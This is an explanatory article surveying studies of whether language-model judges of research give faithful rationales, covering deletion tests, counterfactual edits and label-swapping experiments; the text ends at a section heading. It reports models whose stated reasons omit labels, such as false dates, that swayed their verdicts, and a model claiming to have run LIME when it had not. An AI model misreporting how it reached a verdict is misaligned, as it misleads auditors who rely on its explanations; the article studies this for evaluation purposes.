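# How Far Language Models Can Explain Their Judgements of Research, and What Verification Studies Have Found

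## What a model judge of research does, and what would count as a true explanation

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Since about 2023, researchers have used these models to judge documents. They give the model an abstract and some criteria, and it returns a decision, usually with a sentence or two of reasons. That decision may determine whether a clinical study enters a review that doctors rely on, or whether an auditor ever opens a paper with a faulty table.

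A *model judge* here is a language model asked to classify a document, score it or find faults in it. Its *verdict* is the label, score or list of faults it returns, and its *rationale* is the reasons it writes for the verdict, before or after giving it. People like the rationale because they can read it and argue with it, but it may not explain the verdict.

### From abstract to label

Suppose an abstract reads: "We recruited 120 adults with chronic back pain. Participants were randomly assigned to a walking programme or to usual care. Pain at twelve weeks was lower in the walking group." The person running the judge pastes this below an instruction such as "Name the study design and give a reason". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the end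 of the text, and runs the model again. After a few rounds the output reads "randomised trial", and after a few more it adds the reason, "participants were randomly assigned". The model produces both the label and the reason by this same procedure, with no separate stage in which it looks up how it reached the label and writes that down.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". The models in the study graded chatbot answers, not research. When grading a single answer, the model was told to write a short explanation first, then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program could extract. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The paper lists explainability as one of two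 main benefits, because the judge explains its scores. But the 80% figure measures agreement on verdicts only, so it is not evidence that the explanations are true.

Scholarly uses have multiplied since. A systematic review, which gathers every study on a question, starts from thousands of search results, nearly all irrelevant, and a model can do the first sorting. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that sends each title and abstract to a model with the review's criteria. The model returns a probability of inclusion, a list of reasons and the passages that serve as evidence. Analysts also use models to label grants and papers by topic. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a model classified 9,363 of 58,746 US National Institutes of Health projects as having a substantive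 role for AI. *Research Entity Extraction and Topic Detection from UKRI Grant Proposals* (2026) compares three model-based ways of extracting topics from proposals to the British research funder. Other models score the quality of manuscripts or proposals. Some check papers for errors and now find many real ones.

The screening tool shows a human reviewer the model's probability and highlighted passages, which Kataoka and colleagues call "the basis for the LLM's judgment". Nananukul and Kejriwal keep the model's reasoning "for traceability". Both phrases describe the rationale as a record of how the model reached its verdict. It may be one, but a reader who wants to rely on it needs to know the several ways it could be wrong.

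### Four questions about one label

Suppose a model labels the back-pain abstract "randomised trial" and gives the reason "participants were randomly assigned". Its answer can be checked in four ways: whether the verdict is right, and whether the reason is accurate (true of the document), plausible (convincing to a human reader) and faithful (states what in fact produced the verdict). Small changes to the example can make any one of these fail while the other three hold.

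A study in which patients choose their own treatment is not a randomised trial, even if its abstract says "Participants were randomly assigned to one of two interviewers". A judge that reacts to the words "randomly assigned" would still label it a randomised trial and give those words as its reason. That reason is true of the document, sounds sensible, and names what produced the label, but the label is wrong.

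If the researchers instead randomised forty villages, with everyone in a village getting the same treatment, the study would still be a randomised trial and the label would still be correct. But the researchers would have assigned villages rather than individual participants. If the model processed the sentence as though it concerned individual participants, and the label came from that misreading, the rationale is persuasive and faithful to how the model reached the label, but inaccurate about the study.

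A rationale can also fail on plausibility alone. If a section headed "Interventions" were added to the original abstract and that heading decided the label, a judge that gave the heading as its reason would have the right verdict and an accurate, faithful rationale. A methodologist would still find the rationale weak, because studies without any randomisation use the same heading.

A model's stated reason can be accurate and convincing even if it played no part in producing the label. Suppose a model correctly labels an abstract "randomised trial" and cites its sentence about random assignment. Any reader would accept that reason. But suppose the abstract also contains a trial registry number, and that this number alone produced the label. Deleting the number would then change the label, but deleting the sentence would not. Readers couldn't tell this from the output, and nothing in the stated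 reason would lead them to expect that the model would also label a registered observational study "randomised trial".

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Precision and recall are established measures for scoring verdicts, provided that someone has worked out the right answers. For example, a judge might read 1,000 abstracts, of which 20 report randomised trials, and label 30 of them "randomised trial", 18 correctly. Its *precision*, the share of its positive labels that are right, is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Its *recall*, the share of the real trials that it finds, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Percentage correct is a poor guide here because this judge, with 14 errors, scores 98.6%, while a judge that never used the label would score 98%. For a judge that looks for errors, each fault it claims to have found is a *flag*, and precision is the share of flags that are right.

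Precision depends heavily on how rare relevant records are. Kataoka and colleagues ran one model with the same settings on several collections. Where 14.1% of the records were relevant, recall was 96.1% and precision 53.4%. In five collections on sepsis, where 0.5% to 2% were relevant, recall was between 94% and 100% and precision between 2% and 15%. They instructed the model to include a record when in doubt, which is sensible for screening because a person can discard a false inclusion later but may never see a study the model excluded.

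Some screening studies report *specificity*, the share of irrelevant papers that the judge correctly rejects, instead of precision. One result collected in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) has a recall of 97.1% and a specificity of 37.7%. In the imaginary pile of 1,000 abstracts, a judge with those figures would wrongly accept about 610 of the 980 that are not trials, so its precision would be about 3%.

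None of these numbers touches the rationale. A judge could reach 100% on all of them and attach an unfaithful reason to every label.

### Faithful and plausible

The field's current use of "plausible" and "faithful" comes largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which traces "faithful" back to 1985. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation may convince people whether or not the model was correct. Research documents require a third term, *accurate*, because a rationale about a paper makes a claim about the paper and, by implication, about the model.

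Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a courtroom example. A human judge reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the explanation has legal consequences.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Human graders measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights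 would have nothing to do with how the model works.

Plausibility and faithfulness therefore need separate measurements. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked models to classify film reviews and news articles and to pick out the words that justified each label. To measure plausibility, they compared those words with the ones human annotators had marked. To measure faithfulness, they masked the words the model had picked and measured how much its probability for the label changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that the explanations in their tests largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process.

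Faithfulness remains hard to measure. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and use it as an answer key. The existing tests also rest on different assumptions and may disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strict yes-or-no standard was hopeless because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They wanted faithfulness judged by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of document.

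### Why a reason and its verdict can come apart

Next-token prediction does not require a label and its rationale to have the same causes. The same network produces both with the same abstract in view, but the computation that makes "randomised trial" likely as a label differs from the one that makes "participants were randomly assigned" likely as a reason for it. The model learned to give reasons from many human justifications, in which random assignment is the standard ground for calling something a randomised trial. It could therefore give the same reason whether the label came from the statement about random assignment or from the registry number.

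The order in which a model writes its verdict and rationale matters, and Sun expresses it in symbols. Let *x* be the document with its instructions, *y* the verdict, *z* the rationale, and *p*(*y* | *x*) the model's probabilities for *y* given *x*. If the verdict comes first, the model draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). The rationale plays no part in the first step, so it cannot have caused the verdict. It may still describe the cause correctly, just as a driver who has stopped can truthfully report that there was a dog in the road.

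An explanation may also just fit whatever verdict the model is given. *TRACE* (2025) describes a system in which one model scores the reliability of a statement and another writes a justification for the score. When the developers altered the score before passing it to the second model, for instance from 0.3 to 0.8, 89% of the justifications matched the altered score. They counted this as a success because they wanted the justification to track the score. But it also suggests that the justification is weak evidence for the score, since the second model would usually justify a wrong score too. A model explaining its own verdict might do better, though it would still be working from text that includes the verdict.

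When the reason comes first, the model draws a rationale *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*) and then a verdict *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). The rationale can then influence the verdict, but so can everything else in the document, and the formula doesn't specify how much each contributes. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes written reasoning that helps compute an answer from reasoning that rationalises an answer already settled, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that later computation may not use what the model has written. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an example of this, in which a model working out the perimeter of a triangle wrongly gives the hypotenuse as 16, then continues with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. Conversely, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint in the input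 can act through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it.

Writing the reason first sometimes changes the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became broadly less consistent when told to skip the explanation and give the verdict directly. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), by contrast, reports closer agreement with human annotators when the score came before the explanation. The tasks differed, so the two results need not conflict. Even the loss of consistency does not prove that the judges based their verdicts on what the explanations said, because extra text also gives a model extra steps of computation.

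A prompt's instructions can make it easy to misread whether the model writes its rationale or its score first. A prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required output is a single line in which the score comes before any rationale. Many recent models also write a *reasoning trace*, a stretch of working text, before the reply. The trace may already contain the score that opens the reply, which raises the same question about what produced it.

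### People misreport their reasons too

Models' explanations should be compared with people's, which can also be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually all denied it.

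Zheng and colleagues report a similar case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first. Each time it gave much the same reason, that the answer it chose was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. This is only one case, but later tests have found many rationales that leave out what influenced the verdict.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later responded to cues such as a request to name a detergent, for which the target answer was "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, from 10% to 20%. Asked for their reasons, the students talked about the Tide box or said that their mothers used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their responses by applying a general theory of likely causes,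 without consulting any memory of the process, and are right when the likely cause happens to be the real one. A language model that has learned from human justifications could be right about itself in the same way.

The 1977 evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson stated themselves. Shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and the studies do not show that people could never be accurate. Newer evidence is more favourable to human self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given to each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes,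 and at 0.57 for films. Participants' reports were also more accurate than the estimates of observers who had seen every choice and could earn money for accuracy, which suggests that participants were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. A human screener's stated reason for excluding a paper is therefore fallible evidence, but probably more reliable than the 1977 studies suggest.

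*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On that view, the shoppers could have been right about how they decided while knowing nothing about what had influenced them. This may rescue introspection, but it is little help with a model judge, because someone auditing the literature wants to know about those causes, such as whether the label came from the sentence about random assignment or from the registry number.

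## The words a model says it relied on, and the edits it says would change its verdict

When a model labels an abstract "randomised trial", a tester can often find out whether the sentence about random assignment or the trial registry number produced the label by editing the abstract and running the model again. Two forms of self-explanation can be tested this way. The model may list the words it relied on, and the tester can delete them to see whether the label changes. Or it may write a counterfactual explanation, an edited abstract that it says would get a different label, and the tester can submit that abstract to check the label.

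### Deleting the quoted words

A tester can measure how far the verdict's probability falls when the quoted words disappear, and how far it falls when nothing else remains. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) takes both measures from work by DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Write *x* for the document, *y* for the verdict and *r* for the words that the judge quotes:

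comprehensiveness = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *r* alone)

If the judge relied on the quoted words, comprehensiveness should be high, because the verdict depends on them. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should be enough to produce the verdict.

Suppose the judge gives "randomised trial" a probability of 0.92 on the full abstract and quotes "participants were randomly assigned" as its reason. The probability is 0.88 without those words and 0.55 with only those words. Comprehensiveness, the drop from removing the words, is therefore 0.04, and sufficiency, the drop from keeping only them, is 0.37. The quotation does badly on both, since a good one would have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

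But a faithful quotation can produce the same three figures, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.55, if the document repeats its evidence. For example, the abstract's title may also contain the phrase "a randomised trial". The model may have used both phrases, so that when one is deleted, the other keeps the label's probability at 0.88. The tester can check by deleting more text. If deleting the title phrase alone leaves 0.90 but deleting both phrases leaves 0.20, either phrase was enough to keep the probability high, and the quotation named a real cause, though not the only one. If deleting both still leaves 0.86, and deleting the registry number brings the probability down to 0.20, the quotation named the wrong cause.

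The 0.55 also needs to be compared with the probability the model gives "randomised trial" when it sees no text. The quoted words added a great deal if that probability is 0.05, but almost nothing if it is 0.50. Some of the fall may also come from the unusual input, since four words on their own don't look like an abstract.

### Asking again in a fresh session

These measures need the model's probabilities, which many services do not supply. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) reports that an earlier attempt to work around this had ChatGPT state its confidence as a number, but the numbers were poorly calibrated. The paper instead uses a *self-consistency check*, which needs only the model's answers.

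In their illustration, the tester shows Llama 2 a CV and asks whether the candidate suits a senior software engineering job, and the model answers no. In the same session, the tester asks for an edit of at most five words that would make the answer yes, and the model changes "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". The tester then opens a new session, with none of this conversation in it, and asks the original question about the edited CV. The model answers yes, so the explanation passes. The tester uses a new session because in the old one the model might have answered yes only because it had just been asked for an edit that would produce a yes.

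To test the words a model says it relied on, software blanks them out, and the model classifies the text again in a new session where it may answer "unknown". If the verdict needed those words, the model should no longer be able to classify the text. In a third version, the model blanks out the words itself.

Madsen and colleagues ran all three versions on five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Those models are now far behind the best, so the results are mostly of historical interest. A good result for one model on one task was a poor guide to other models and tasks. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals passed consistently on only one of the four tasks, film reviews. Its word lists passed on two of the other three tasks but did poorly on film reviews. Mistral 7B, a tenth of the size, gave much better word lists for film reviews than any other model. Rewording the prompts made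 little difference to Llama 2 70B.

A model could pass this kind of test by blanking out the entire text, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. It could also pass without any access to its own processing, if it had learned well enough both how people classify texts and how they would edit them. For similar reasons, Parcalabescu and Frank have argued that such tests measure consistency and not faithfulness. This may matter little to an auditor, because an edit that reliably flips a judge's label shows how the judge behaves, however the model came up with it. A failure is less informative, because another prompt might have drawn out a better explanation.

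Madsen and colleagues discarded every text that the model had misclassified, because a wrong first label can make an unedited text look like a successful counterfactual. That is sensible for measuring faithfulness, but it limits the study's use for auditing, because an auditor would most want the misclassified texts explained.

### Attributions computed from outside the model

A *computed attribution* scores each word's influence on the verdict without asking the model which words mattered. The most direct method blanks out one word at a time and records how far the verdict's probability falls. In effect, this measures comprehensiveness for single words. SHAP, a popular method, tries many combinations of words and divides the credit for the verdict among the individual words. LIME also tries many altered versions of the text, then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's answers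 near the original text and uses the weights as scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the label's score backwards through the network and divides it among the input words.

Brandl and Eberle compared models' self-explanations with human annotations and with attributions computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. They tested four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Mixtral families on sentiment in three languages and on signs of forced labour in news articles. The words the models picked matched the human annotations more closely than the computed attributions did, but the models' picks and the attributions were about equally faithful.

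### Edits that change too much or too little

A counterfactual explanation is *valid* if the edited text changes the verdict in a new session. It is *minimal* if no smaller edit would have changed it. A valid edit can still explain very little. If a judge replaced an abstract's entire methods section with a description of a postal survey, the verdict would surely change, but nobody would learn which part of the original had mattered.

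Checking minimality is hard for ordinary prose, because nobody can try every possible edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got round this with very small documents. Each described a person or a house by two to four facts, and the model predicted whether the person earned over $50,000, whether the house cost over $1.5 million, or whether the person had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible combinations of facts, so the researchers collected the model's verdict on every one. They then knew exactly where each verdict changed, and could compute how far an edit overshot:

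excess distance = *d*(original, edited version) − *d*(original, nearest case with the other verdict)

Here *d* is a measure of distance on which 1 is the full span of the data.

The study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, most edits flipped the model's verdict but were far larger than necessary. All of o3's edits flipped the verdict, but they exceeded the smallest change that would work by 16% of the data's span on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 often set every feature to its maximum, giving 10,000 square feet and four floors. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest that would work.

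Mayne and colleagues then told the models to make the smallest edit that would flip the verdict, and explained how they would measure size. Many of the edits were now too small. On the income task, the average share of edits that flipped the verdict fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's edits worked, though those overshot the minimum by just 1% or 2%. The share of edits that flipped the verdict with the smallest possible change rose to 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any task. Reasoning models had no clear advantage.

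Unstable verdicts probably don't explain most of the failed edits. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits failed under every wording. The models could also calculate the distance measure reliably, so the likely cause is that they predicted their own verdicts poorly, even with only two facts to consider. When a model judges research, the practical danger is that it proposes an edit too small to change its verdict. It may claim that it would have rejected the abstract if the sample had been 100 instead of 120, when it would have accepted it at 40.

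Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful about counterfactuals, provided somebody checks them. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, they tested three small models and concluded that prompting for counterfactuals could give faithful, easily verified results. The next year they tested larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and were more cautious. They found that counterfactuals did not necessarily change the verdict, and suggested that the words a model quotes are its "guess" at an explanation, drawn from its training data.

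Their remedy was to have the model write several varied counterfactuals, run each one to test whether it flips the verdict, and keep those that do. They also give a formula for the number of tries needed. If the tries are independent and each has a 40% chance of working, five tries give at least one success 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. Randl and colleagues found this procedure 16 times faster than SHAP on average.

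Larger models are better at proposing edits that change their own verdicts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (September 2026), tested ten open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its verdict 4% of the time and the largest one's did so 89% of the time, averaged over three ways of prompting. In the Qwen family, the rate rose from 12% for the smallest model to 87% for the largest. Overall, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

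The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that more capable models did no better at locating their boundaries. Kalyvas and colleagues counted an edit as close if most of the original text survived, and did not look for the smallest edit that would change the verdict. One of their examples turns "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into a review that calls the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The edit flips the verdict but replaces every criticism at once, so a reader can't tell whether changing "dull" alone would have been enough.

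Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the model name the decisive words first and then edit only those. They report that this made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that human annotators had marked, but lowered the flip rate. In their figures, however, the flip rate was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and lower in 9. The reported pattern does hold on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. With the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on human-marked evidence rose from 43% to 60%, while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. A prompt can therefore make a model's explanations more like a human expert's but less accurate about how the model reaches its own verdicts.

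### A test on matching records

The most thorough comparison of the two forms of self-explanation comes from database research on *entity resolution*, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, as when a reviewer removes duplicate references before screening. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B match records of cameras, beers, restaurants and other items in ten datasets. Each model also scored the importance of every field or word and edited the records to reverse its verdict.

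To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of fields, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how well the model matched records after each step. If the scores are faithful, performance should drop sharply at the early steps, leaving a small area under the curve. They ran the same test on scores computed by other methods. One of these methods, CERTA, copies values into a record from another record that the model treats differently, until the verdict flips. The table gives averages over the datasets, with ranges across three ways of prompting. The hybrid method in the last column applies CERTA after starting from the model's own suggestions.

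| | Self-explanations | CERTA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area under the curve, fields removed (lower is better)** | | | |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| **Word-level edits that reversed the verdict** | | | |
| ChatGPT-5 | 73–78% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75–78% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–71% | 100% | 100% |

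CERTA's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the method searches until it finds an edit that works. It also derives its importance scores by altering records and watching the verdict, much as the test does. Still, that is what a faithful explanation should get right, and the models' own explanations often didn't. (The table leaves out the results for edits to whole fields. Teofili and colleagues print identical figures there for ChatGPT-5 and Llama on all ten datasets, which looks like a copying error.)

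The self-explanations were also inconsistent with one another. Claude's rankings of the fields under different prompts had an average correlation of only 0.31 to 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For ChatGPT-5, the average was 0.61 to 0.66. Only 1% to 45% of the fields the models edited, depending on the model and prompt, were among those they had just ranked as most important, compared with 53% to 76% for CERTA.

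Claude's scores were also much less faithful when its verdict was wrong than when it was right. The gap was nearly 0.5 on the area measure, but shrank to 0.09 when the prompt included worked examples. ChatGPT-5 and Llama showed almost no gap. If Claude's pattern holds for research documents, its explanations would be least faithful for its wrong verdicts, which are the ones an auditor most needs to catch.

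Teofili and colleagues then asked each model, in 20 conversations, how it had calculated its importance scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, and gave the formulas. LIME requires running the model on many altered versions of the input, which had not happened. In several replies ChatGPT-5 said the values were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a rule of thumb. Llama named different methods for different records, including word frequency and the similarity of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Claude consistently described a simple rule, in which fields that differ count against a match and fields that agree count for it, and said it had not run LIME.

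Teofili and colleagues regard Claude's answers as the most transparent of the three. They were the least misleading, but a consistent and modest explanation may still be wrong, and the experiment did not test whether Claude's scores came from the rule it described.

A serious drawback of computed methods is that they must run the model again for each altered record. The hybrid method, Ellmer, reduces this computation by collecting the features the model ranks highest under three different prompts and keeping those that come up most often. A computed method then tests only these. Teofili and colleagues report nearly the same quality as the full computed methods for between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens, although in their abstract they claim a saving of only "up to an order of magnitude". Ellmer could miss a feature that drove the label, such as a registry number, if the model never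 mentioned it.

### Training models to explain themselves better

Developers could instead train models to give more faithful explanations, but they need examples to train on, and nobody has a list of a model's true reasons. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate examples. For two Tulu 2 models, they blanked out each word of a short text in turn and found the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's verdict. They then trained the models to name that word, blank it out, or replace it to flip the verdict.

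On social media posts, the share of the larger model's one-word explanations that passed the self-consistency check rose from 14% to 26% for naming, from 11% to 20% for blanking, and from 30% to 60% for replacing. Training the model on correct labels alone did not have this effect.

Even after training, 26% of the words the model named passed the check. But the most influential words that Doi and colleagues could find, which they had computed for training, passed only 30% of the time for this model. In most posts, it seems, deleting any single word would not change the verdict, because the remaining words were enough to support it. The model's score was therefore close to the best that any one-word answer could achieve. Low pass rates in other studies may have the same explanation, but readers can't tell unless researchers report what the best available answer would have scored.

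The training carried over to other styles of explanation. Models trained only to name the words that influenced their sentiment judgements also got better at blanking those words out and at writing counterfactuals. Transfer to new subjects was weaker. Learning to name words in posts raised the pass rate by 7 points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4 points on sorting news headlines. Models trained on blanking out or replacing words did poorly on new tasks. Some pass rates fell even on tasks the models had been trained on, such as the larger model's rate for counterfactuals on the sentence task, which dropped from 24% to 19%. These results don't show that the same training would improve an ordinary paragraph of reasons, which is what a judge of research usually writes.

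### From thirteen words to a whole paper

The social media posts and sentences in that study averaged about 13 words, and the income task had two facts. Film reviews are longer, but nearly everything in a review bears on the same simple verdict. The product records went up to a couple of hundred tokens, where length alone did little harm. Every method did worse on an artificial dataset with 210 fields per pair of records, where ChatGPT-5's area under the curve rose to between 0.61 and 0.69. The number of separate things that might matter, which is large in a research paper, could be a bigger obstacle than the number of words.

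A paper's design may also appear in several places, such as the title, abstract, methods and a flow diagram. Deleting any one of these mentions would probably not change the verdict, even if the model had used it. Testing combinations of deletions soon requires a lot of computation. Blanking out each word of a 300-word abstract in turn takes 300 runs, and the model reads about 90,000 words in total. An 8,000-word paper takes 8,000 runs and 64 million words, and testing every pair of words would take about 32 million runs. Testers can blank out whole sentences or sections instead, but the results are less precise.

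Some verdicts rest on what a paper lacks. If a judge marks a trial down because the authors never say how they concealed the treatment allocation, the tester has no quoted text to delete. The tester would have to write and insert the missing sentence, then see whether the verdict improves. None of these studies tried that on a research paper.

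## Influences on the verdict that the rationale leaves out

Deleting the words that a judge quotes can show whether those words mattered, but it can't reveal the influence of something the judge never quotes, such as the document's date or the author's listed university. To find such an influence, a tester usually has to suspect it first and then run an experiment on it.

### Swapping the labels

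The tester chooses a *cue*, a label that should not affect the verdict, and attaches it to some material. The model returns a verdict and a rationale. The tester then changes only the label and asks again in a new session. After doing this for many items, the tester measures how far the verdicts moved and counts how many rationales mention the label.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this experiment on judges that choose the better of two texts. In one version, the prompt said that the first text dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. In the next run, the two dates changed places. The study reports two measures:

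verdict shift rate = *p*(first text chosen | first labelled new, second old) − *p*(first text chosen | first labelled old, second new)

cue acknowledgement rate = rationales that give the label as a reason ÷ all rationales

In a test on 100 pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and in 42 pairs when it was labelled 1950. The verdict shift rate was therefore 72 − 42 = 30 percentage points. GPT-4o wrote 200 rationales across the two runs and never gave the date as a reason, so its acknowledgement rate was 0%.

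The paper's text defines the verdict shift rate slightly differently, as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but its tables report the difference above. If 36 pairs flipped towards the newer label and 6 towards the older one, 42 verdicts would have changed, but the difference would still be 30. The difference is probably the better measure of a label's influence because random flips tend to cancel out, though it understates how many individual verdicts were unstable.

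The acknowledgement rate can also understate how faithful a judge is, because its denominator includes every rationale. If a date decides 30 pairs in 100, a judge has no reason to mention it in the other 70, so even a perfectly faithful judge might score only about 30%. A rate of zero is still too low, because a faithful judge would mention the date in the pairs it decided.

### Stories and answers with false labels

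*The Silent Judge* used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' explanations of factual questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for creative writing. Both judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured the text with the newer date. On answers, the shift was 30 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Gemini. On stories, it was 16 and 4 points, respectively.

Labels about a text's source also affected the verdict. Both models preferred a text labelled as human-written to one labelled as a language model's, by 16 points (GPT-4o) and 22 points (Gemini) on stories. GPT-4o preferred an "expert" answer to one from an unknown source by 18 points. Several other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

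The acknowledgement rate was zero for both models, both kinds of text and every label. The rationales cited clarity, fluency and completeness instead. The models had to give their choice before their reason, and they might have mentioned the labels more often if they had been required to reason first.

A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows its results on stories for two of the labels. A positive shift means the model favoured the newer date or the "educated" author.

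| Judge | Date: shift (points) | Date: acknowledged | Education: shift (points) | Education: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories depended heavily on a false date, but none of its rationales mentioned the date. Labels for the author's age also shifted verdicts on stories by 7 to 29 points in the five models other than Gemma, and the rationales didn't mention those labels either.

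The paper's title overstates the case, though. On factual answers, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned them in 57% and 76%. Even with these mentions, the date shifted Gemma's verdicts by 37 points and Qwen's by 32. Both models hardly ever mentioned the date when they judged stories, so a test on one kind of document may be a poor guide to how open a judge will be on another.

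Mentioning a factor in a rationale does not prove that it influenced the verdict. The author's ethnicity appeared in 25% of Gemma's rationales on factual answers and 46% of Qwen's, but ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by 0 and −3 points respectively. No model's rationales mentioned gender, and this omission was probably accurate, since gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points, with no consistent direction.

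Some of these labels may be relevant. A medical explanation written in 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely than a stranger to get the answer right. A judge that uses such information may be reasoning sensibly, at least about factual answers, but a faithful rationale would then include the label as one of its reasons.

Neither study used research papers, and all the models they tested are now well behind the best. The results show that a model can leave large influences out of its rationale, but they don't give a rate that an auditor could apply to a current model reading abstracts.

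### Hints in exam questions

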